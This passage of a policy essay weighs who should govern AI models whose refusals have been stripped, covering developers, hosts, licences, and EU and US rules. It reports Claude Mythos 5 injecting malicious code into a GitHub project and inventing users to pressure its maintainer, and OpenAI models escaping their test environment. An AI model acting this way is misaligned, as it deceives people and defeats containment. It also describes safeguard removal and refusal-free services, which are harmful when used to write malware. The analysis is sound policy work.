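The act test is weakest against someone who works entirely in private. A blackmailer can alter a model at home, use it against one victim and never share it. He looks the same as a researcher if judged by the act of alteration. The test also works poorly for published research. A paper on why models refuse contains no modified model, but others can use its findings to make one, as happened after the 2024 discovery about refusal. Banning such papers would also have prevented the defences based on that discovery.

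### The precautions

Precautions limit what can go wrong even if everyone involved is trustworthy. GAO's report withholds the prompts and methods its investigators used and doesn't identify which service gave which answer. According to MeriTalk, the investigators used research, surveillance and expert advice to verify what they could safely test.

The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, so OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans came from. GAO pointed to its description of its methods, but readers can't judge for themselves how much the models contributed because they can't see the exchanges. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

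The July break-in shows why precautions need a test of their own. OpenAI had a legitimate purpose and qualified staff, and it hadn't given outsiders the less restricted models. But its precautions failed to keep the models inside their test environment. Anthropic had a similar problem. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that during a simple security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub and invented users who pressed the project's maintainer to accept the change.

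Two of the best-funded AI companies therefore misjudged how isolated their own systems were. A university experimenting with a small language model doesn't need the same protection, because the model couldn't do what Mythos 5 did. Precautions have to match a model's capability, or they will either be useless or burden harmless work. Precautions are also hard for outsiders to check, since a laboratory can say its computer is offline without anyone verifying it.

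### The precedent of risky pathogen research

Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. Research that helps predict a pandemic can also show someone how to start one. The United States calls work "dual-use research of concern" if its results could foreseeably be misapplied to cause serious, widespread harm.

US rules issued in 2012 and 2014 covered 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and seven kinds of experimental result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Researchers first checked whether their work fell under the rules. A committee at their institution then reviewed it and worked out with the funding agency how to limit the risk. From 2017, the health department also reviewed proposals for research expected to create especially dangerous pathogens before funding them. A 2024 policy combined and widened these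 reviews, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

The system combines several of the tests. The list of agents and results covers capability, the containment rules cover precautions, and people who handle the most dangerous agents must pass a government security check. Having a good purpose doesn't exempt researchers from these requirements, because nearly all of them have one.

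It has failed in at least three ways. By 2011, two teams with American government funding had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A federal advisory board considered the danger only when the teams were ready to publish. It first recommended leaving out important details, then changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both papers.

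The rules also had gaps in coverage. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by mail. A private company had paid for the work, so American funding rules didn't apply. Finally, the wording was vague. GAO reported in 2023 that the health department had not made clear what "reasonably anticipated" meant, although that phrase was part of the test for which projects it would review.

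Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with biological, chemical and nuclear technology, and the comparison partly holds. A published paper is as hard to recall as published weights, and the escape of OpenAI's models looks much like a laboratory leak. But a pathogen experiment needs a laboratory, trained staff, supplies and usually a grant, and each gives someone a chance to intervene. Modifying a model may need none of these. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, which is too fast for a review committee to meet.

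Someone who reads a virology paper still has to repeat the work, which is difficult even for trained people, while someone who downloads a copy of a modified model has the finished product. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI companies could detect malicious use much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens, but this works only when requests go through a company. Biology-style review is therefore realistic for universities, AI developers and firms that sell access, but it offers very little control over hobbyists.

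### The tests applied to four cases

| Test | University team alters a model offline | Incident responder uses a modified model | Hobbyist publishes a modified model | Company sells access to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, with a proposal to check | Defence, with a real attack to point to | Often unclear, and downloaders have their own | Defence, though customers may have other aims |
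| Person | Known to an employer | Known, but perhaps not vetted in time | Often just a username | Company known, customers barely checked |
| Capability | Usually modest | May need to be high | Varies widely | High for GLM-5.3 |
| Act | Private alteration | Private use | Irreversible publication | Wide access that the seller can withdraw |
| Precautions | Fairly easy to take | Possible, but under time pressure | None that bind downloaders | Few, though more are possible |

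The university team is the easy case because all five tests support its work. A team doing work like the Waterloo group's experiments on tamper resistance can run small models on an offline computer and delete the altered copies afterwards.

Research can stay legitimate while its risk rises. Suppose a team that had removed the safeguards from a weaker model did the same to one as capable as GLM-5.3 and gave it tools for acting on a network. The researchers and their purpose would be the same, but they would need much better isolation, and a stolen copy could do far more harm. An ethics committee that asks only whether the research is worthwhile would miss this added risk.

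The tests can give conflicting answers about an incident responder, even when nobody doubts that the responder is legitimate. A security team investigating a break-in needs a model that understands sophisticated attacks, but that capability also makes the model dangerous. Mishcon de Reya says that commercial models regularly refuse authorised attack simulations and analysis of real attackers' tools, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. The firm considers running open weights locally the only reliable way to do such work at present. It would prefer graded access with real accountability, which would let a trusted responder use a strong hosted model.

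Hugging Face managed with an unmodified open model, so a responder should try one before removing any safeguards. If it refuses, altering a copy privately is a reasonable next step, as long as the machine is isolated and the team controls who can use the model. The responder's need doesn't justify a public collection of modified models, because a security team can probably alter its own copy. Financial Times journalists, who had less relevant expertise, did so in under ten minutes. A team that prepares and tests its copy before an attack also doesn't have to trust a stranger's version during one.

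Three of the tests are much less useful when applied to the hobbyist. Suppose she publishes a modified model because she wants it to write violent fiction. Her purpose is harmless and she may be willing to give her name, but neither fact limits what thousands of downloaders do, and no precaution she takes at home applies to their copies. The remaining tests are capability and the act of publication. The act test gives the same result for every modified model, while the capability test distinguishes a small model that writes stories from one that can attack a browser.

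The capability test is the better guide. Publishing one more weak model without safeguards adds little risk when the public can already download thousands, and a blanket objection to publication would also apply to Perplexity's version of R1, which restored answers about Chinese history. The objection is stronger for a model near the level of Mythos, because its publication can't be undone and writing fiction doesn't require a model that capable. The capability test doesn't work for models that harm people directly at low capability, such as an image editor adapted to undress real people. These should be judged by what their makers adapted them to do.

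Abliteration.ai is the hardest case for anyone who relies on a single test. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company built its main product on GLM-5.3 and advertised it for hacking and security tests that other models refuse. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company runs the modified model itself and doesn't offer the weights for download. By the act test, this is better than what the hobbyist does, because the company can still withdraw the model.

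So far the company has made little use of that control. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can add their own restrictions, and the company is working on preventing violence, but SC Media reports that it has no robust identity checks. In its October announcement of a cheaper model, which Wright reproduces, the company also promises "zero input/output retention". If it keeps no record of requests or answers, it will struggle to investigate misuse. Wright reports that TechCrunch's journalists got the company's AI to write code for stealing passwords and to comply with a request about growing a dangerous pathogen. The pathogen request has nothing to do with defending computers, so the product goes well beyond its stated purpose.

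Abliteration.ai's defenders could reply that GLM-5.3 was already public and had weak safeguards. That reduces the risk added by removing them, but not the risk added by running the model for people who lack the hardware. The cheaper version widens access further. Wright reports that it also runs on GLM-5.3, but the company named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its announcement. DeepSeek's model did much worse than GLM-5.3 on Anthropic's harder hacking test, although Abliteration.ai may be using a newer version. Under a capability test, the company's expensive product might therefore need stricter conditions than its cheap one.

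SC Media reports that some security firms value such models for advanced attack simulations, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. That demand is a good reason to offer the service, but not to offer it without checking customers' identities, since a security firm can prove who it is and show a client's written permission. Abliteration.ai could ask for both, keep records for investigations and block requests about pathogens, and still serve the defenders it says it was founded for.

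## Who should draw the line

The developers who publish weights, the hosts that store them, governments, or researchers could apply these tests. A good decision-maker would know enough about a model to predict what people will do with it, answer to the people who bear the consequences, and be able to enforce its decision. A candidate often has some of these qualities but not others. A developer, for instance, usually knows its own model best but doesn't answer to the victims of a fraudster who uses it.

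### One permissive decision is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem that arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. Suppose 20 developers have models of about the same ability, and publishing any one of them would do more harm than good. Each developer judges the question independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

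1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The chance of a harmful release is 64%, even though each developer had a 95% chance of judging correctly. This can happen without anyone being reckless or malicious, because the decision falls to whoever underestimates the danger most.

The chance that at least one developer errs depends on how many there are, how often each errs, and whether they judge independently. With five developers who each err 5% of the time, the chance is 23%. With 20 who each err 1% of the time, it is 18%. If 20 developers with a 5% error rate all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance falls towards 5%. Real developers are not fully independent, because they use many of the same tests and watch each other's releases.

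Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think, for example by following a majority vote. In the invented case, the chance that 11 or more of the 20 developers independently make the same mistake is less than one in a billion. But competing companies have little reason to hold such a vote, and a company that loses the vote can still publish.

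The same problem arises after a release, with many more people involved. Sokhansanj's 2025 survey found modified models from 1,303 accounts. If each account holder had a one-in-a-thousand chance of modifying and publishing a particular new model, there would be a 73% chance that at least one did. For a popular model, it is close to certain. One developer removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes. A developer that publishes weights is therefore also deciding, in practice, that a version without refusals will exist. Hosts and regulators can still affect how easily people find that version and what happens to those who misuse it, but nobody can reverse the release.

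### Developers

A developer has complete control of a model, and the best information about it, until it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used this control in August 2026, when it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

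Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days earlier than it had promised. By 2 September people had downloaded the model 94,403 times, as noze's *GLM-5.3* reports. Others had already published compressed versions, one set of which had 74,544 downloads. Z.ai could not have recalled these copies if it had changed its mind that week.

The effect of the delay is unclear. The published version refused none of the 13 simulated attacks Irregular gave it, so Z.ai evidently did not use the time to make the model decline such work. Security partners could use the two weeks to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but they could also have made use of two months. Z.ai chose the length of the delay, the testers and the standard for release. It also had a commercial reason to publish quickly, since a lead over rival open models may last only a few months.

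Western developers judge their own releases too. Verdict reports that Meta says it assessed its 30-billion-parameter model Muse Glimmer for open-weight release under its own Advanced AI Scaling Framework. OpenAI set the limit on how dangerous gpt-oss could be. These judgments may well be correct, but the developer gains from a release while much of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. Product liability could give those people a claim against the developer, but courts haven't yet settled whether it covers published weights.

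### What licences forbid

Developers can also attach conditions to the weights. The use policy for Llama 4, reproduced in the licence collection ScanCode LicenseDB, bars any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and Meta makes the policy part of the Llama licence. Google's policy for its older Gemma models, also reproduced there, bars attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters", and the *Gemma Terms of Use* make it binding on anyone who uses the models.

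*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers filter training data and train refusals based on the uses their policies prohibit. Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore removes the policy's technical enforcement, leaving only the contract.

In 2026 some of the largest Western developers dropped the contract as well. Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't limit what people use the software for (Brand and Lambert, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) confirms that Meta's newest open model has this licence. OpenAI had chosen it for gpt-oss a year earlier, and asked people in a short usage policy to obey the law.

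| Model | Licence | Does it forbid removing safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own, with a use policy | Yes |
| Older Gemma models | Google's own, with a use policy | Yes, if the removal circumvents safety filters |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | No |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | No |

Dropping these clauses would probably leave the public only slightly less protected, because they mostly restrain people who were unlikely to do harm. A company with lawyers will obey a clause like Meta's, but a fraudster working offline won't, and Meta has no way of finding out. The clause also makes no exception for research, so read literally, it covers tamper-resistance tests like the Waterloo group's. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers and public bodies that aren't sure whether the policy permits their work, which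 suggests the uncertainty is common.

Some Chinese developers have added conditions of a different kind. Brand and Lambert report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells access to the model or fine-tunes it for customers. GLM-5.3's licence lets people modify the model and sell the result, but a company that runs or fine-tunes the model for others must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates together earn more than $10 billion in 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

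That condition would apply to the biggest cloud companies, which can afford to check their customers, but not to Abliteration.ai, the start-up that sells access to a GLM-5.3 without refusals, unless it has very rich affiliates (a term the licence doesn't define). There is some security reason to start with large cloud companies, because they could reach more people. But the condition depends only on revenue, and a licence meant mainly to prevent misuse would set conditions based on what the seller has done to the model.

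### Hosts

Hosts have more practical power over modified models than developers do, because most people get these models from a few websites. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) studies how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models, decide what to remove. It distinguishes three grounds on which a host could act: what the uploader intends a model for, what people are known to have done with it, and what it could be used to do. Intent is the easiest to judge, because uploaders name and describe their models. To judge the other two, a host would need to follow events outside its platform or test the models itself, and both take substantial resources.

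Hugging Face draws the line largely by intent. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, which records the policy as of May 2026, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself show that someone designed the model for either purpose.

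According to ConductAtlas, the policy requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that a model could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. A language model that no longer refuses requests could often produce written versions of both, so a strict reading might rule out many of the modified models on the site. But "appropriate steps" is vague enough to permit nearly all of them.

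In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available, although people had to accept conditions to download it. Other users' models also remained, including some that their makers advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

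If the name was the reason, an uploader can avoid the rule by choosing a blander one. The name is also weak evidence of bad intent, because security firms also call their authorised attack simulations "offensive security". Hugging Face could address both problems by testing capability instead, and set stricter conditions for any modified version of a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, whatever its maker calls it.

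Experts disagree about what the host should do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research on refusal underlies much of this work, said he felt "a bit torn".

A host can also leave the decision to licences. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face's policy in 2023 banned content that violated an applicable licence, and that the company used this rule against a model that apparently made recordings of Xi Jinping singing. The licence of some of the model's underlying software prohibited "political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden were still up. GitHub had received requests in 2021 to remove such Xi tools,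 many of which stayed accessible in Europe.

The same rule could justify removing modified versions of Llama 4, since Meta's licence forbids removing safeguards, but not modified versions of Muse Glimmer. Neither decision would depend on how dangerous the models were. A host that enforces every licence is enforcing whatever terms each developer chose. One developer's terms protected a head of state from satire, though another's might protect the public from malware.

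### GitHub's rule on attack code

GitHub has dealt with a similar problem for longer, because security researchers use it to publish code that shows how to exploit software flaws. They publish the code so that others can check their systems, and they normally wait until the software's maker has issued a fix. In March 2021, GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already using those flaws, but many researchers objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub.

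GitHub then drafted a rule against malware tools that support ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower rule against using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware during an attack. Researchers could keep publishing dual-use code, and GitHub could still stop attackers who relied on its service.

This was a sensible compromise for code, but it would be less effective for models. GitHub can see when an attack runs through its servers, but it can't see the harm a modified model does on somebody else's machine. Code that exploits a particular flaw also loses most of its value once people install the fix, while a modified model remains useful for new attacks.

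GitHub's approach fits hosted applications better. Hugging Face runs many models for the public on its own machines, in what it calls Spaces, so it can see how people use them. AI Forensics, which had tested the image-editing tools there, also set up its own tool, which recorded requests without making any pictures. Moon reports that the tool received 1,081 submissions within a week, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor. If a non-profit could learn this in a week, Hugging Face could find out which of its hosted tools people use mainly for abuse. Yet only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited moderated their output.

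For sexual images, the rule is clear and the main problem is enforcement. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that in June 2026 Hugging Face hosted tools built to make fake nudes of sitting members of Congress and other public figures. Its policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent. The company had removed some similar tools after earlier press investigations, but many others remained.

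Hosts are only partly accountable to the people their decisions affect. Uploaders who disagree with Hugging Face can complain to the company or take the dispute to a certified outside body. But the company reserves the right to moderate other content as AI develops, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria or process. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face adds a conflict of interest, since Nvidia profits from open models and published the July 2026 letter in their defence. Researchers were suspicious of one GitHub removal because Microsoft owns the site, and critics may be similarly suspicious of Nvidia whenever Hugging Face leaves a dangerous model up.

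### The European Union's rules

Governments can compel developers and hosts to act, and in democracies they answer to voters and courts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, but exempts those that publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some of the paperwork. The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are public.

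The Act has much less effect on people who modify a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. If a model cost $200 million to train and someone strips its refusals for $200, they have spent one-millionth of the original cost.

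The threshold makes sense for deciding who should document a model's training, since a company that has done a third of the work knows things that the original developer doesn't. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. The Commission can't fix this by lowering the threshold, because a threshold low enough to cover safeguard removal would also cover almost every firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents. A rule for modified models would have to be based on what the modification does.

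Hosts largely fall outside the European rules too. Gorwa and Veale examined the Act while it was still a proposal and found that it treated hosts as neither developers nor users of AI. The strictest parts of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, the much larger of the two main hosts, reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. Regulators can still order a takedown under more general product-safety powers.

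Some newer laws avoid these problems by naming a particular harm. Moon reports that the EU and the UK have both taken steps to ban applications that "nudify" people. According to Transformer, Britain has passed a law against distributing such tools, although it had not taken effect in June 2026. Under a law like this, it doesn't matter whether a tool ever had safeguards or who removed them. This approach works for software made to do one harmful thing, but not for a general model, which the same person can use to write malware and to summarise contracts.

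### American proposals and mandatory testing

The United States had no comparable rule for open models when the dispute over them grew in July 2026. Reports then suggested that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Press coverage sometimes made the idea sound broader. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026), for example, presented it as a possible ban on open-weight AI. The companies behind the July letter opposed any premature restrictions. By mid-August, Axios reported that the Trump administration still appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

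A ban on Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse. As Dario Amodei argued in his July statement for Anthropic, people who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But a ban would have stopped Hugging Face, an American company, from using GLM 5.2 to investigate the break-in to its own systems. It also wouldn't address the danger that worries Amodei most, an authoritarian government using powerful AI itself, because such a government doesn't need to publish the weights.

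Amodei wants to address that danger in other ways, by ending sales of advanced chips to China and acting against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Both measures would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

To prevent misuse, he proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model reliably does what people intend). He also welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as those built by start-ups and universities. Mandatory testing would directly address the unilateralist's curse, because 20 developers would no longer each decide alone whether their own model was safe.

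A lot depends on which version of a model the examiners test. They have to remove an open model's refusals to see what it can do, but if they removed a closed model's filters, they would overstate what the public can get from it. The fairest approach would be to test each model in the most dangerous form a stranger could obtain. Experts would try hard to make an open model dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and equally hard to get past the safeguards on a closed model's public service.

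An open model would fail this test more often than an equally capable closed one. Developers of open models could object that the test favours companies like Anthropic, and it would help those companies. But the difference in results would come from a real difference in control over the model, as long as examiners don't go easy on closed services. The GAO investigators' success with four closed chatbots is some evidence that closed models would not pass automatically. Examiners would also have to consider how well a company protects its weights from theft.

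Governments have some experience of such testing. In July 2026, the American and British AI institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes their findings as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disagreed the following month, warning that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But he was responding to GLM-5.3, a stronger model than Kimi K3, and OpenAI competes with its developer, Z.ai. Disagreements like this are a good reason to have someone other than a competitor do the testing.

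Someone still has to decide what test result would prevent a release, and Amodei's statement doesn't specify one. That threshold would also have to apply in more than one country. Amodei says that testing must be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

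The American order against Fable 5 in June shows the difficulty of drawing the line nationally. Nolan points out in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to its subscribers the morning after the order and promised to publish the weights a week later. American officials could get Anthropic to switch off a model, but they had no such power over Z.ai in Beijing. A purely national test would therefore restrict what American developers publish, but not what Americans can download. It would still be useful if American developers reached a dangerous ability first, because it would give defenders time before a foreign model caught up.

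### Researchers

Researchers understand the risks of their own experiments better than a regulator would, but they have few ways to restrain each other. University ethics boards mainly review research on human participants, so they may never see a proposal to alter a model on an offline computer. Universities could have the boards also review work on models above a certain level of ability, but people working outside institutions would escape review, as they do under pathogen rules.

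In 2022 the Swiss researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on over 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for hate speech. He let it post on the board more than 30,000 times, made a video about the experiment and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Well-known researchers called the experiment unethical, partly because the board's users had not agreed to take part.

By then the posts were public and anyone could download the model, so the criticism came too late to prevent either. Researchers' disapproval still had an effect because Hugging Face, which hosted the model, could act on it. Gorwa and Veale describe how the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that made it easiest to use. The company's staff later blocked access completely.

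Professional norms don't always favour restriction. Security researchers persuaded GitHub to narrow its rule on attack code, and the evidence suggests they were right, since defenders use that code to test their own systems. This is a good reason to consult researchers about where to draw the line, but they don't represent everyone who could be harmed. A security researcher who wants unrestricted models will rarely be the victim of a scam or a fake nude picture.

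Independent evaluators such as Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute are better placed to judge a particular model, because they test it and have no stake in its sales. But they often depend on the developer for access before a release, and they can't block the release if the results are bad. Mandatory testing would give their findings consequences, as long as the developer couldn't choose a lenient evaluator and pay it directly.

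### When the central decision is wrong

Giving the decision to a single authority, as the unilateralist's curse seems to favour, means that nobody else is allowed to correct that authority's mistakes. If a regulator has a 5% chance of misjudging each release, its chance of making at least one mistake in 20 releases is again 64%. Some of those mistakes will block models that would have done more good than harm.

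Adding more authorities can make that problem worse. Suppose 20 governments can each block a release worldwide, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks a safe model is then 64%. The most cautious government decides the outcome, just as the most permissive developer did in the earlier case.

The June order against Fable 5 may have been a mistake of this kind by a central authority. Its effect was limited because people could use other models in the meantime. If the same officials had controlled every capable model, including open ones, people would have had no alternative, and outsiders could not have used a comparable model to check whether the danger was real.

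Defenders of central control can reply that withholding a model, unlike publishing it, is reversible. This argument is strong when the possible harm is a pandemic, but weaker when a government has its own reasons not to reverse the decision. For example, a ministry that blocks a model for answering questions about Tiananmen Square will not unblock it after more tests.

Several measures would make a regulator's mistakes easier to find and correct. The regulator could publish its reasons and as much of its evidence as is safe, and let developers appeal to a court. A refusal to allow release could expire after six months unless the regulator renewed it on new evidence. Independent researchers could examine the withheld model through structured access, so that people other than the regulator and the developer could assess what it can do.

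The authority should also decide on only a few models. The case for a single decision is strongest when one mistaken release could kill many people, and very few models could plausibly cause that. For the rest, it is better for 20 developers to decide separately, because users can switch models when one developer is too strict, and a developer that is too permissive with a weak model adds little risk.
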